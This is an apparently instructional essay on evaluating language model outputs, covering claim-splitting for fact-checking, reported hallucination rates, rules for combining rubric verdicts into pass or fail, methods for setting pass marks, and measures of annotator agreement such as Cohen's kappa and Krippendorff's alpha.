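### How much the splitter matters

The effect of the splitter depends on the kind of text. On biographies and similar factual topics, current splitters make few mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context.

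Medical advice is much harder to split. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied three splitters to the same 300 answers to patients' questions. They also labelled every claim from three of the answers as valid or invalid.

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 |

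One answer said that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's splitter turned this into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which the answer never asserted. VeriScore avoided most such errors by extracting very few claims, and it found none in 15% of the answers. A large part of an answer can therefore go unchecked even when a high share of the extracted claims are valid. The hand check is very small, and the researchers used their own definition of validity, but the difference in the number of claims is too large to be due to chance.

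*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses a different problem, the conditions attached to a claim. One example is that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If this counts as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua counts the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year fails only one of the three units. That is fair to a mostly correct sentence about France, but it gives too much credit when the condition is what matters, as in "safe for children" with the wrong age limit.

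On 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, with the largest Qwen model as checker, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two other splitters. The choice of splitter made little difference here, but the human scores were based on FActScore's way of counting facts, so the test favors splitters that count in a similar way.

Finer splitting doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised the F1 score by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence. It made almost no difference when the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim, and on another dataset without matching evidence it lowered F1 by 0.07. But when a compound claim is left whole, a model may accept it after finding support for only part of it, as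 the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found. As a compromise, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, check simple sentences whole and break up only the complicated ones. They report better results with all five models they used as checkers.

An evaluator comparing models should use one splitter, keep it unchanged, and report the average number of claims with the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) also recommends removing any claim that the original sentence does not support, which would have caught "The tests are rare".

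### What recent models score

Models have little room left to improve on FActScore, the 2023 biography test. With web access, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% on the FActScore prompts, according to OpenAI's chart for its 2025 models, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without web access, the rate was 3.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. ChatGPT's share of unsupported facts in 2023 was 41.7%. Error rates have clearly fallen, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the checkers and evidence were different.

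The same models made more errors when answering prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three figures for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
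| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The number of correct claims per answer, shown in the last column, is worth reporting in other evaluations too. GPT-5-main had a lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but it also made about one fewer correct claim per answer, so some of its advantage may come from saying less.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate in its announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back in just over a day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes and said most evaluations vary by a few points. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. The rate described in the card is the share of answers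 with any error, measured on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, so it is not comparable with a share of incorrect claims in ordinary conversations.

### Accurate and useless

A model can raise its share of supported claims without becoming more useful. In an example from *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. Setting a target number of facts does not prevent this, since 64 such sentences would meet a target of K = 64. *Core* therefore counts only claims that are informative and different from each other.

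Refusing also helps a model's score, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the requests, and counting each refusal as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that describes her parents, her removal from the line of succession and her half-brother's reign, but doesn't explain how she got back into the succession and became queen.

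The usual solution is to rate accuracy and coverage separately, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, do for models that inspect photographs of products for defects. Faithfulness measures whether the stated details are right, and completeness measures how many of the known details the explanation gets right. A wrong verdict on whether the product is defective scores zero on both. With a correct verdict, one wrong detail reduces faithfulness by 0.5 and a second by another 0.25, while an omitted detail costs nothing. Completeness gives 0.5 for the verdict and 0.25 each for the type and location of the defect. For a hazelnut with a crack at the top left, the rules give these scores:

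| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defective, with a crack at the top left | 1 | 1 |
| Defective, with a crack at the bottom right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Defective, with a hole at the bottom right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Not defective | 0 | 0 |

The verdict with no explanation gets full marks for faithfulness, while the explanation that identified the crack but gave the wrong location for it gets half. Any of the eleven models in the study would rank first or second on faithfulness if it gave only verdicts.

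Two of the researchers rated 220 explanations by hand for both qualities, and the ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.79. Much of that correlation comes from explanations with wrong verdicts, which rated poorly on both. Among the 165 explanations with a correct verdict of "defective", the correlation was lower, at 0.67, mainly because some were accurate but vague and others mixed right and wrong details.

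AnomalyJev's faithfulness score covers only the verdict, type and location. One model often added a count, such as "there are 2 anomalies", which the score did not check. Splitting the explanation into whatever claims it makes would include the count, but it would not help measure completeness, which requires knowing what the explanation should have said. The image datasets provide this by recording the type and location of each defect, but for a biography or a research report, somebody has to write the list of required facts.

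## Combining verdicts into a pass or a fail

A grader who has checked a report against 26 criteria has 26 verdicts, and somebody still has to decide whether the report passes. Evaluators mostly use four rules, alone or together:

- **Weighted sum.** Add up the points for the criteria the output meets, and pass it if the total reaches a threshold.
- **All required criteria.** Pass the output only if it meets every criterion, or every criterion marked as essential.
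- **Minimum number.** Pass the output if it meets at least, say, 10 of 30 criteria, whichever ones they are.
- **Veto.** Fail the output for one serious error, whatever else it gets right.

A rule that uses a weighted sum or requires a minimum number of passes lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Examiners call such rules compensatory, and they use the term conjunctive for rules that require a pass on every part.

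### What a weighted sum can hide

Sharma and colleagues combine their weighted criteria for research reports like this:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric lists four things the report should include, with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of −4.

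| Report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all but the criterion worth 4 | 10 ÷ 14 | 0.71 |
| Also commits the fault | (10 − 4) ÷ 14 | 0.43 |
| Meets all four but commits the fault | (14 − 4) ÷ 14 | 0.71 |
| Meets only the criterion worth 5 | 5 ÷ 14 | 0.36 |

Sharma and colleagues do not set a pass mark. If an evaluator set one at 0.7, two of these reports would pass, although neither should. The paper defines a report that misses a criterion worth 4 as fundamentally flawed, and a fault worth −4 as one that makes a report actively harmful or invalidates its reasoning.

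Raising the pass mark to 0.75 would fix the problem in this small example but not in a long rubric, where each criterion has less effect on the weighted score. If 26 criteria have an average weight of 3, the total is 78, and missing one worth 5 lowers the score by only 0.06.

### Requiring every criterion

Many recent tests of AI agents use a conjunctive rule, under which an output passes only if it meets every required criterion. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work, requires all criteria because its rubrics contain only must-haves. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow an organisation's standing policies, argues for the strict rule on the grounds that a workflow with one violated control has failed. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, requires only the criteria labelled "crux" or "critical".

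A strict rule also prevents an empty answer from earning credit. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on questions about large spreadsheets. About a third of its 791 criteria forbid an error or apply only if the answer mentions something, so an empty answer meets them. A simple average would give that answer partial credit, but under the strict rule it fails every task because each rubric also requires some content. The best model passed 38.3% of attempts.

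How well a strict pass rate measures usefulness depends on what the rubric requires. In *ShellBench*, a test of everyday errands, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, using files that contained outdated and conflicting records. The agents also had to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. In 828 of 846 attempts, the agent chose the right restaurant, but only 220 attempts met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because the agent did not name the required sources.

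The pass rate is 26%, but it would be 87% if naming the sources were optional. The user asked for the sources, and anyone who wants to check the recommendation needs them, but someone who only wants a dinner recommendation would be happy with nearly all of the 828. It is better to publish the most common reason for failing next to the pass rate, because readers can't tell from "26%" alone what kind of failure it describes.

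### How grader errors compound

Strict rules, such as requiring an output to pass every criterion, are very sensitive to grader mistakes. Suppose a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an output meets. An output that meets all 26 criteria then passes all of them only 0.95²⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. A weighted sum is affected much less, because the same output still scores about 0.95 on average.

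There are several ways to soften the rule:

| Rule for a rubric of 26 criteria | Chance that a perfect output passes |
|---|---|
| Meet all 26 | 26% |
| Meet at least 25 | 62% |
| Meet at least 24 | 86% |
| Meet the 6 essential ones | 74% |
| Meet all 26, each decided by a majority of three gradings | 83% |

*HANDBOOK.md* reports a second pass rate that allows one failed criterion. This separates near misses from complete failures, but the failed criterion may be the one that matters most. It seems safer to allow failures only among the less important criteria.

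Repeated grading helps if the evaluator takes a majority vote. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of scientific work, instead grades each criterion that needs a model's judgment three times, averages the scores, and requires at least 99.9 points out of 100. If a pass/fail criterion is worth 3 points, one fail in three gradings lowers the total by a whole point, and the output fails. This rule in effect requires all three gradings to be passes, which gives the grader three chances to make a mistake. With the error rate assumed above, a perfect output would pass 26 such criteria only 2% of the time.

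Koc and colleagues measured an error rate not far from the assumed 5%. In a sample selected partly by their model grader's verdicts, the grader failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people judged met, or 8%. If those errors were independent and equally common in all attempts, no model could have averaged more than about 60% on the whole test, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%. Either the sample has a higher rate of wrong fails than the whole test, or the errors are concentrated in some attempts.

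Grading errors could quite plausibly be concentrated in a few criteria, because a grader that misreads a badly worded criterion may misread it for every output. Most tasks would then be graded fairly well, but a few would be nearly impossible to pass. A majority vote over repeated grades would not help, since the grader would repeat its mistake. The remedy is to check, for any criterion that almost every output fails, whether the outputs are bad or the grader is wrong.

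Although a strict rule produces these false fails, it produces few false passes. The same grader passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed, or 16%. An output with two real failures passes only if the grader misses both, which would happen at most 2.5% of the time if the errors were independent. A strict rule therefore suits an evaluator who considers false passes worse than false fails.

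### Vetoes for serious errors

The answer claiming that African rulers sold captives to Chinese merchants in the 1950s met all three criteria about the rulers, so it would pass even under a strict rule. It would fail under a veto on errors about who bought the captives or when.

Professional examinations have long used vetoes, where some critical errors fail a candidate regardless of the other marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses vetoes for tests of people who work with an AI assistant. It cites data from one medical school in which many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety.

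It is hard to stop the list of vetoes from growing until it includes every mistake. Peh and colleagues call an error serious only if it meets four conditions: it is in the delivered work or the record of how the person used the AI; it would mislead the recipient, or harm or embarrass the organisation; a marker can point to it; and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The last condition ties the standard to ordinary professional work, so an error does not become acceptable just because AI systems often make it.

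They also prefer to cap the result rather than deduct marks. An unfilled field in a template keeps the result below the pass mark, and an error that would mislead the recipient keeps it below the most basic level. Good work elsewhere cannot raise the result above the cap, but the marks for that work remain visible. Each fault counts only once. If the marker is unsure whether the error occurred, the owner of the test decides.

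*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, similarly recommends defining "cardinal errors" in advance. In its approach, the examiner sets the table that converts points into grades, and a program applies it. This prevents a model grader from applying the table more leniently to an answer that makes a good impression.

A wrong veto does more damage than most grading mistakes because nothing can offset it. In the *ShellBench* comparison, people confirmed only 10 of the 17 fails that the model grader gave on safety criteria. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to have a person check every veto before it counts. If serious errors are rare, this takes little time.

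A milder version sets a minimum score for each part of the output. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades everyday web tasks by scoring each component of the result from 1 to 5. An output passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. With ten equally weighted components, an output with nine 5s and a 2 scores above 90% overall but still fails. Individual checks, such as whether a cited page supports a claim, inform these scores but cannot fail an output by themselves. That is sensible when a page won't load, but riskier when the page contradicts the claim, because the grader of that component decides how much the false claim counts.

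### Requiring a minimum number

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit to a medical answer that meets fewer than 10 of 30 criteria. It has 2,500 cases in Chinese and counts all criteria equally. To set the threshold, the researchers had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians grade the answers. The average answer met 10.19 criteria, which the researchers rounded to 10.

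Answers that reach the threshold get partial credit:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than 10

An answer that meets 10 of the 30 criteria scores 4.8%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and an answer must meet all 30 to score 100%. The eleven models in the study met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this formula.

The formula subtracts nine from the number of criteria each answer meets, so it would lower the scores even if every answer reached the threshold. GPT-5.2, the best model, met 15.6 criteria on average. If each of its answers had met exactly that many, it would have scored about 32%, close to its actual 32.9%, so nearly all of its drop comes from the subtraction. Zheng and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without reaching the threshold. Some answers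 do, since 2,608 of the 27,500 met 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero. The threshold did not change the models' ranking by average share of criteria met.

The threshold of 10 is also open to question. The median physician met 9 criteria, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would score zero. The threshold also comes from physicians' grading, but GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, scored the models. On a shared set of answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An answer that physicians would credit with 10 criteria might get only 7 from GPT-5.1. Using the same threshold with a new grader requires checking that both graders are equally strict.

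Zheng and colleagues say that the threshold is for comparing models, not a clinical pass mark. It could not easily serve as one, because an answer can pass by meeting any ten criteria. An answer about chest pain could therefore pass without telling the patient to call an ambulance.

### When there are too few criteria

Strict rules can also fail because the list is short. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested whether nugget scores could explain which of two answers a user preferred. They used about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, where people vote between the answers of two AI systems that search the web. A model wrote about 12.5 nuggets per comparison and labelled each as vital or okay.

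TREC's main measure in 2024 counted only vital nuggets that the answer fully covered. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found this too strict for their data, particularly when there were few nuggets, so they also counted okay nuggets and partial coverage. With two vital nuggets, an answer can score only 0%, 50% or 100% under the strict measure, so many pairs of answers will tie even though one is clearly better. The researchers don't report results under that measure, so the size of the problem is unknown.

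The more lenient score matched the user's vote in 54.7% of the comparisons won by the first answer and 52.5% of those won by the second. Because a tie was also possible, these rates are well above chance, but they are too low to predict an individual vote.

A short list of essential facts is less of a problem for a pass/fail decision than for ranking. Two facts are enough if they are what the answer needs, but they don't help rank two answers that both contain them.

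### How examination boards set a pass mark

A threshold such as 0.7 needs a justification. A review of clinical examinations in South Africa, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, calls the traditional 50% an arbitrary figure that may not match the competence required. Examination boards often use the Angoff method instead:

1. A panel of judges describes a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough to pass.
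2. For each question, every judge independently estimates the chance that this candidate would get it right.
3. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The total is the pass mark.

An evaluator could apply this to a rubric by having judges estimate how likely a barely usable report is to meet each criterion. If the average estimates for four criteria with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 are 90%, 80%, 50% and 30%, the borderline report earns 4.5 + 3.2 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 9.8 of 14 points, which makes the pass mark 0.70. A report that misses only the criterion worth 4 still scores 0.71 and passes. Under a compensatory rule, even a well-chosen pass mark can let points on other criteria make up for missing an essential one, so essential criteria need their own requirement.

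The method depends heavily on the judges. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten faculty members set a pass mark for a 120-question examination. They had all received the same training and did not discuss their estimates. One judge's estimates averaged 59% and another's 81%. The researchers subtracted one standard error of measurement, about 4.5 points, from the panel's average of 69.1%. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, a study of training for a procedure on newborns, required judges whose estimates differed by more than 30% to justify them until they reached a consensus.

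Kassab and colleagues also asked five language models for estimates. The models' average was 68.9%, and they differed less from each other than the faculty did. The same number of students passed under either mark. This is encouraging, but it comes from one examination for medical students and does not show that models can judge what a barely acceptable AI report looks like.

Angoff panels for AI outputs seem to be rare or absent so far. One shortcut is to use a pass mark set for people. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compared models with the passing standard of professional privacy examinations, roughly 66% to 83% of questions correct. This comparison shows whether a model would pass the examination, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could do the job, because the examination was designed for people, who rarely answer hard questions well and then fail simple ones.

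Borderline regression, which the South African review also describes, may suit AI outputs better. Examiners score each performance against a checklist and separately rate it as a clear pass, borderline or a clear fail. A statistical fit then gives the checklist score that corresponds to "borderline". The method needs many candidates, which is a problem for a small medical school. But an evaluator can generate hundreds of outputs in an afternoon, though people would still have to rate them.

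### Does length buy a pass?

If longer reports score higher, a fixed pass mark favours them. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's research systems, so length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in those systems' scores. The correlation was lower for Perplexity's system, which wrote the shortest reports.

Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why longer reports score higher. Longer reports may contain more of what the criteria ask for, in which case they deserve the higher score, or graders may favour long reports even when they check one specific point at a time. The researchers lean towards the first explanation but acknowledge that only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same could separate the two.

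*ClinConsensus* found a similar pattern in medical answers, also consistent with either interpretation. Length had almost no correlation with the score overall (0.06), but the correlation rose to 0.21 once the analysis controlled for the model and the case.

An evaluator could run a simple version of the missing experiment by taking reports that narrowly failed, padding them with repetition, and grading them again. If some now pass, the grader is rewarding length. If none pass, longer reports probably score higher because they cover more.

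## Measuring whether annotators agree

If two careful people would grade the same output differently, its result depends on who grades it. To test for this, evaluators have at least two people grade the same outputs separately, then compare the verdicts.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* presents RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items that each pair one criterion with one output. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern the logs of coding agents. The researchers gave a trial task to four professional annotation teams for the reports and five for the logs, and hired the most accurate team for each. The hired annotators and a separate in-house group then marked whether each output met its criterion, without seeing each other's verdicts.

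Written rules left the annotators less to decide for themselves. They had to accept paraphrases, look for evidence in the whole output, and mark a criterion as not met unless the output showed that it was. In an agent's log, a plan to do something didn't count as doing it. The two groups gave the same verdict on 90.4% of items, and the researchers settled the roughly 235 disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

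### Four measures of agreement

**Raw agreement** is the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict, here 90.4%. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for chance. Two annotators who graded by tossing coins would agree half the time.

**Cohen's kappa** makes that allowance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

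RuVerBench's kappa is 0.808 and its observed agreement is 0.904, which implies a chance agreement of (0.904 − 0.808) ÷ (1 − 0.808) = 0.50. The final labels are consistent with this figure. 54% of them are "met", and two annotators who each marked a random 54% of items "met" would agree on about 0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50 of the items.

Now suppose each annotator passes 95% of items and they still agree on 90.4%. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than their actual agreement, and kappa falls to about zero. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 items.

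| | Each passes 54% | Each passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the item | 492 | 902 |
| Both fail the item | 412 | 2 |
| They differ | 96 | 96 |
| Raw agreement | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

In the second case, each annotator fails 50 items, but only two of these are the same, about as many as chance would produce. The annotators agree on nine items out of ten but hardly at all on which outputs are bad, which is a serious problem if the purpose of grading is to catch bad outputs. An evaluator who expects few failures should therefore measure agreement on a sample with more of them, for example by adding outputs from weaker models.

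**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For two annotators giving pass/fail verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as kappa. It also works with more annotators, missing annotations, and numerical annotations. The "nominal" version treats all disagreements as equally large. The "interval" version takes the size of the difference into account, so two annotators who count one and two errors in a text disagree less than two who count one and five.

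**Macro-F1** is the average of the F-scores for each type of verdict. It is only 0.49 in the second case above, because the F-score is 0.95 for passes but 0.04 for fails. Evaluators mostly use it to compare a model grader with human labels. Unlike kappa and alpha, it doesn't correct for agreement expected by chance.

### What to report

The most useful figures to publish are four counts: both annotators pass, both fail, only the first passes, and only the second passes. Readers can use them to calculate every measure above and to see whether one annotator is more lenient than the other, which kappa does not show. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, had two models grade reports from three research systems. The models disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of them Gemini-3-Flash passed the criterion and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed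 it.

Their results also include a case in which raw agreement was higher for one group of criteria but kappa was higher for the other. On reports by Google's research system, the two models agreed on 77.2% of the core criteria and 73.0% of the nice-to-have ones, while kappa was 0.314 for the core criteria and 0.417 for the others. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 67% for the core criteria and 54% for the others, so raw agreement was higher on the core criteria because verdicts on them were more lopsided toward one outcome.

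Pooling different tasks can make agreement look better than it is. In RuVerBench, 39% of report criteria were met, compared with 83% of coding-log criteria. Some of the apparent agreement comes from both groups of annotators passing most of the coding criteria. Calculating chance agreement separately for reports and logs, using the final labels, lowers the overall kappa from 0.81 to about 0.77. If raw agreement was 90.4% in both domains, kappa would be 0.80 for reports and 0.66 for logs.

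The logs seem to have been harder to grade. Measured against the final labels, the in-house group's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was 93.6% for reports and 86.2% for logs, but the hired annotators scored about 95% on both.

A report should also describe any filtering of the criteria before agreement was measured. RuVerBench measured agreement after removing the ambiguous criteria, and agreement on the full set would probably have been lower.

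Finally, the report should name the version of kappa, because values from different versions can't be ranked against each other. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini-3-Flash with reference labels on 100 invented chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, the model gave the reference label 87% of the time, and kappa was 0.642. On how natural the answer sounded, rated on a four-point scale, it gave the exact label no more than 58% of the time, yet kappa was 0.719. For the rating scales they used a weighted kappa, which counts a one-step miss on a four-point scale a ninth as much as a three-step miss. They warn against reading the two figures as a ranking.

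### From single criteria to whole systems

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how thoroughly AI research reports cover a subject, also measured agreement on individual criteria. Ten PhD-level annotators worked on 3,695 report-criterion pairs from 12 reports. For each pair, two annotators judged whether the report covered a particular relationship between two topics, such as how one early computer game grew out of another. Their kappa was 0.841 before a third annotator settled the disagreements. This is strong agreement, but each report accounts for about 300 pairs, so one unusually clear or muddled report could shift the kappa noticeably.

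Experts agreed much less when they had to choose between whole reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports on the same question. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

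The researchers deliberately made the task hard by filtering out weak reports, keeping the two best for each question, and not allowing the experts to declare a tie. The experts would surely have agreed more often when comparing a good report with a bad one.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) measured agreement at three levels on the same outputs. Three researchers from the project marked errors in 240 short texts that four systems generated from data such as weather forecasts, hockey results and phone specifications. Alpha was 0.37 for agreement on which words were wrong, 0.58 for the number of errors in each text, and 0.90 for the average number of errors per system.

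| What the annotators judged | Source | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an output meets a criterion | RuVerBench | Cohen's kappa, two levels | 0.81 |
| Whether a report meets a criterion | Huang and colleagues | Cohen's kappa, three levels | 0.84 |
| Which of two reports is better | Lv and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 |
| Which words are wrong | Song and colleagues | Nominal alpha | 0.37 |
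| How many errors a text has | Song and colleagues | Interval alpha | 0.58 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | Song and colleagues | Interval alpha | 0.90 |

Narrow checks may well produce more agreement than overall preferences, but the table doesn't show that they produce twice as much, because the studies also used different tasks, annotators and measures. A fair test would have the same people grade the same reports both ways.

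The three figures from Song and colleagues are easier to compare, although the measure changes between the first and the second. Some disagreements about words concerned only where an error began, such as whether to mark "5000 mAh" or "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Two annotators can also mark entirely different errors in a text and still arrive at the same count, and averaging over many texts cancels much of the remaining difference. The systems were also easy to tell apart, averaging between 0.22 and 4.47 errors per text on hockey summaries. An alpha of 0.90 is therefore good evidence for the ranking of these four systems but little evidence that the annotators would agree on a particular text, which is the agreement needed to decide whether one report may be published.

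Averaging did not meaningfully improve agreement on errors labelled "misleading", for which alpha was 0.02 for words, 0.03 for texts and −0.07 for systems. If the annotators had shared a standard but applied it carelessly, their averages should have moved closer together. More likely, they had different ideas of what counts as misleading, in which case grading more texts would not have helped.

### Two levels or three

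Many graders can choose "partly met" as well as "met" and "not met". Huang and colleagues compared three model graders with the human labels, once with all three levels and once with "partly met" counted as "not met". Merging the two levels raised macro-F1 for every grader. They note that Sharma and colleagues found the same trend.

Part of this rise comes from having fewer levels. If a grader guesses, giving each verdict as often as it really occurs, its F-score for each verdict equals the share of cases with that verdict. The shares add up to 1, so the average F-score is 1/3 with three levels and 1/2 with two. A grader that guesses only some of its verdicts will therefore also score higher with two levels, even if it is no better at judging the outputs.

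The last column below estimates this effect for the three graders, assuming that each one either knows the answer or guesses in this way.

| Model grader | Macro-F1, three levels | Macro-F1, two levels | Gain in points | Gain expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 | 8.7 | about 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 | 12.2 | about 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 | 23.5 | about 9 |

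On this rough estimate, guessing accounts for more than half of the gain for Gemini and Qwen and about 40% of it for DeepSeek. The estimate simplifies how graders guess. Real graders often confuse neighbouring levels, and merging "partly met" with "not met" removes every disagreement between those two. Merging can't turn an agreement into a disagreement, so raw agreement must rise or stay the same.

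The comparison also does not show that graders decide better with only two choices, because the models gave three-level verdicts and the researchers merged the levels into two afterwards. Testing this would require asking for two-level verdicts from the start.

Measured agreement also depends on which levels the evaluator merges. The two graders of the triangle-trade answer chose "partly" and "yes" for the fact about firearms, so they agree only if "partly" counts as a pass.

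People can use a middle level consistently if the guideline defines it well. The annotators for *DRBench Pro* reached their kappa of 0.841 with all three levels. Their guideline reserved "partly met" for reports that cover a substantive part of the requirement but omit an essential detail, and counted a mere mention of the topic as "not met". Two levels are simpler and sufficient for a pass/fail decision, but a third is useful to a developer who wants to know which reports nearly passed.

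### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the criterion

Annotators can agree perfectly on whether a report meets a criterion but disagree on whether the criterion should be required. One report in *DRBench Pro* covers the origins of roguelikes, dungeon games with random levels and permanent death. One of its grading criteria is about the predefined "seeds" that some games use to generate large worlds. Annotators would agree that the report doesn't mention seeds. It is much less clear whether a history of the genre needs to, and Huang and colleagues themselves call the point an optional technical extension.

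Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these criteria from links between Wikipedia pages, so the kappa of 0.841 measures agreement only on whether reports cover those links. To see how much the choice of model mattered, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild the test and tried ten cases. The average score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and that of Grok 4.5 fell from 51.3% to 37.6%. The four models they compared ranked the same by average score, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank by about half. The questions changed along with the criteria, so the new criteria may not explain the whole drop.

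In another experiment, they kept every verdict fixed and changed only how much each one counted. Three experts rated the overall quality of 72 reports. Among reports on the same question, a simple count of the criteria met had an average correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.83 with a formula that rewarded covering many branches of a subject and following connected points within a branch, an improvement that could not have come from better agreement on verdicts.

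The ten assessors of nugget importance often disagreed about which facts were vital, so agreement on importance is worth measuring too. The usual way of writing criteria makes this difficult. For *ResearchRubrics*, for example, experts discussed and revised each list before it was final, so nobody can tell how much they would have agreed on their own. An evaluator could measure this by having two experts separately mark each draft criterion as mandatory or optional before they talk, then calculating kappa on those marks.

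### When both verdicts are reasonable

Some disagreements are not mistakes. An item has what researchers call rating indeterminacy if people who understand it and apply the guideline correctly can still reach different verdicts. Agreement measures can't distinguish this from carelessness, as the preferences collected by Lv and colleagues show. At least two explanations fit their figures:

- Every pair has a better report, and each expert picks it 83% of the time.
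- In 43% of pairs one report is obviously better. The rest are a matter of taste, and the experts split as if they had tossed coins.

Both explanations predict that two experts agree 71.4% of the time and that all three agree on about 57% of pairs. All three actually agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

Which explanation is right affects how often a model trained or tested on these labels can match them. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit. That is right under the second explanation, because no model can predict votes that are effectively random. Under the first, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority vote 92% of the time. Three votes per pair are too few to show which explanation is right, but nine could be enough. Most pairs would split about seven to two under the first explanation, while many would split five to four under the second.

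Once a disagreement has turned up, the evaluator can adjudicate it, rewrite the criterion, drop the criterion, or keep both views.

Adjudication suits cases that the evidence can settle. For example, rereading the triangle-trade answer's sentence about military and political advantages would probably settle whether the answer includes the claim that the trade increased the rulers' power.

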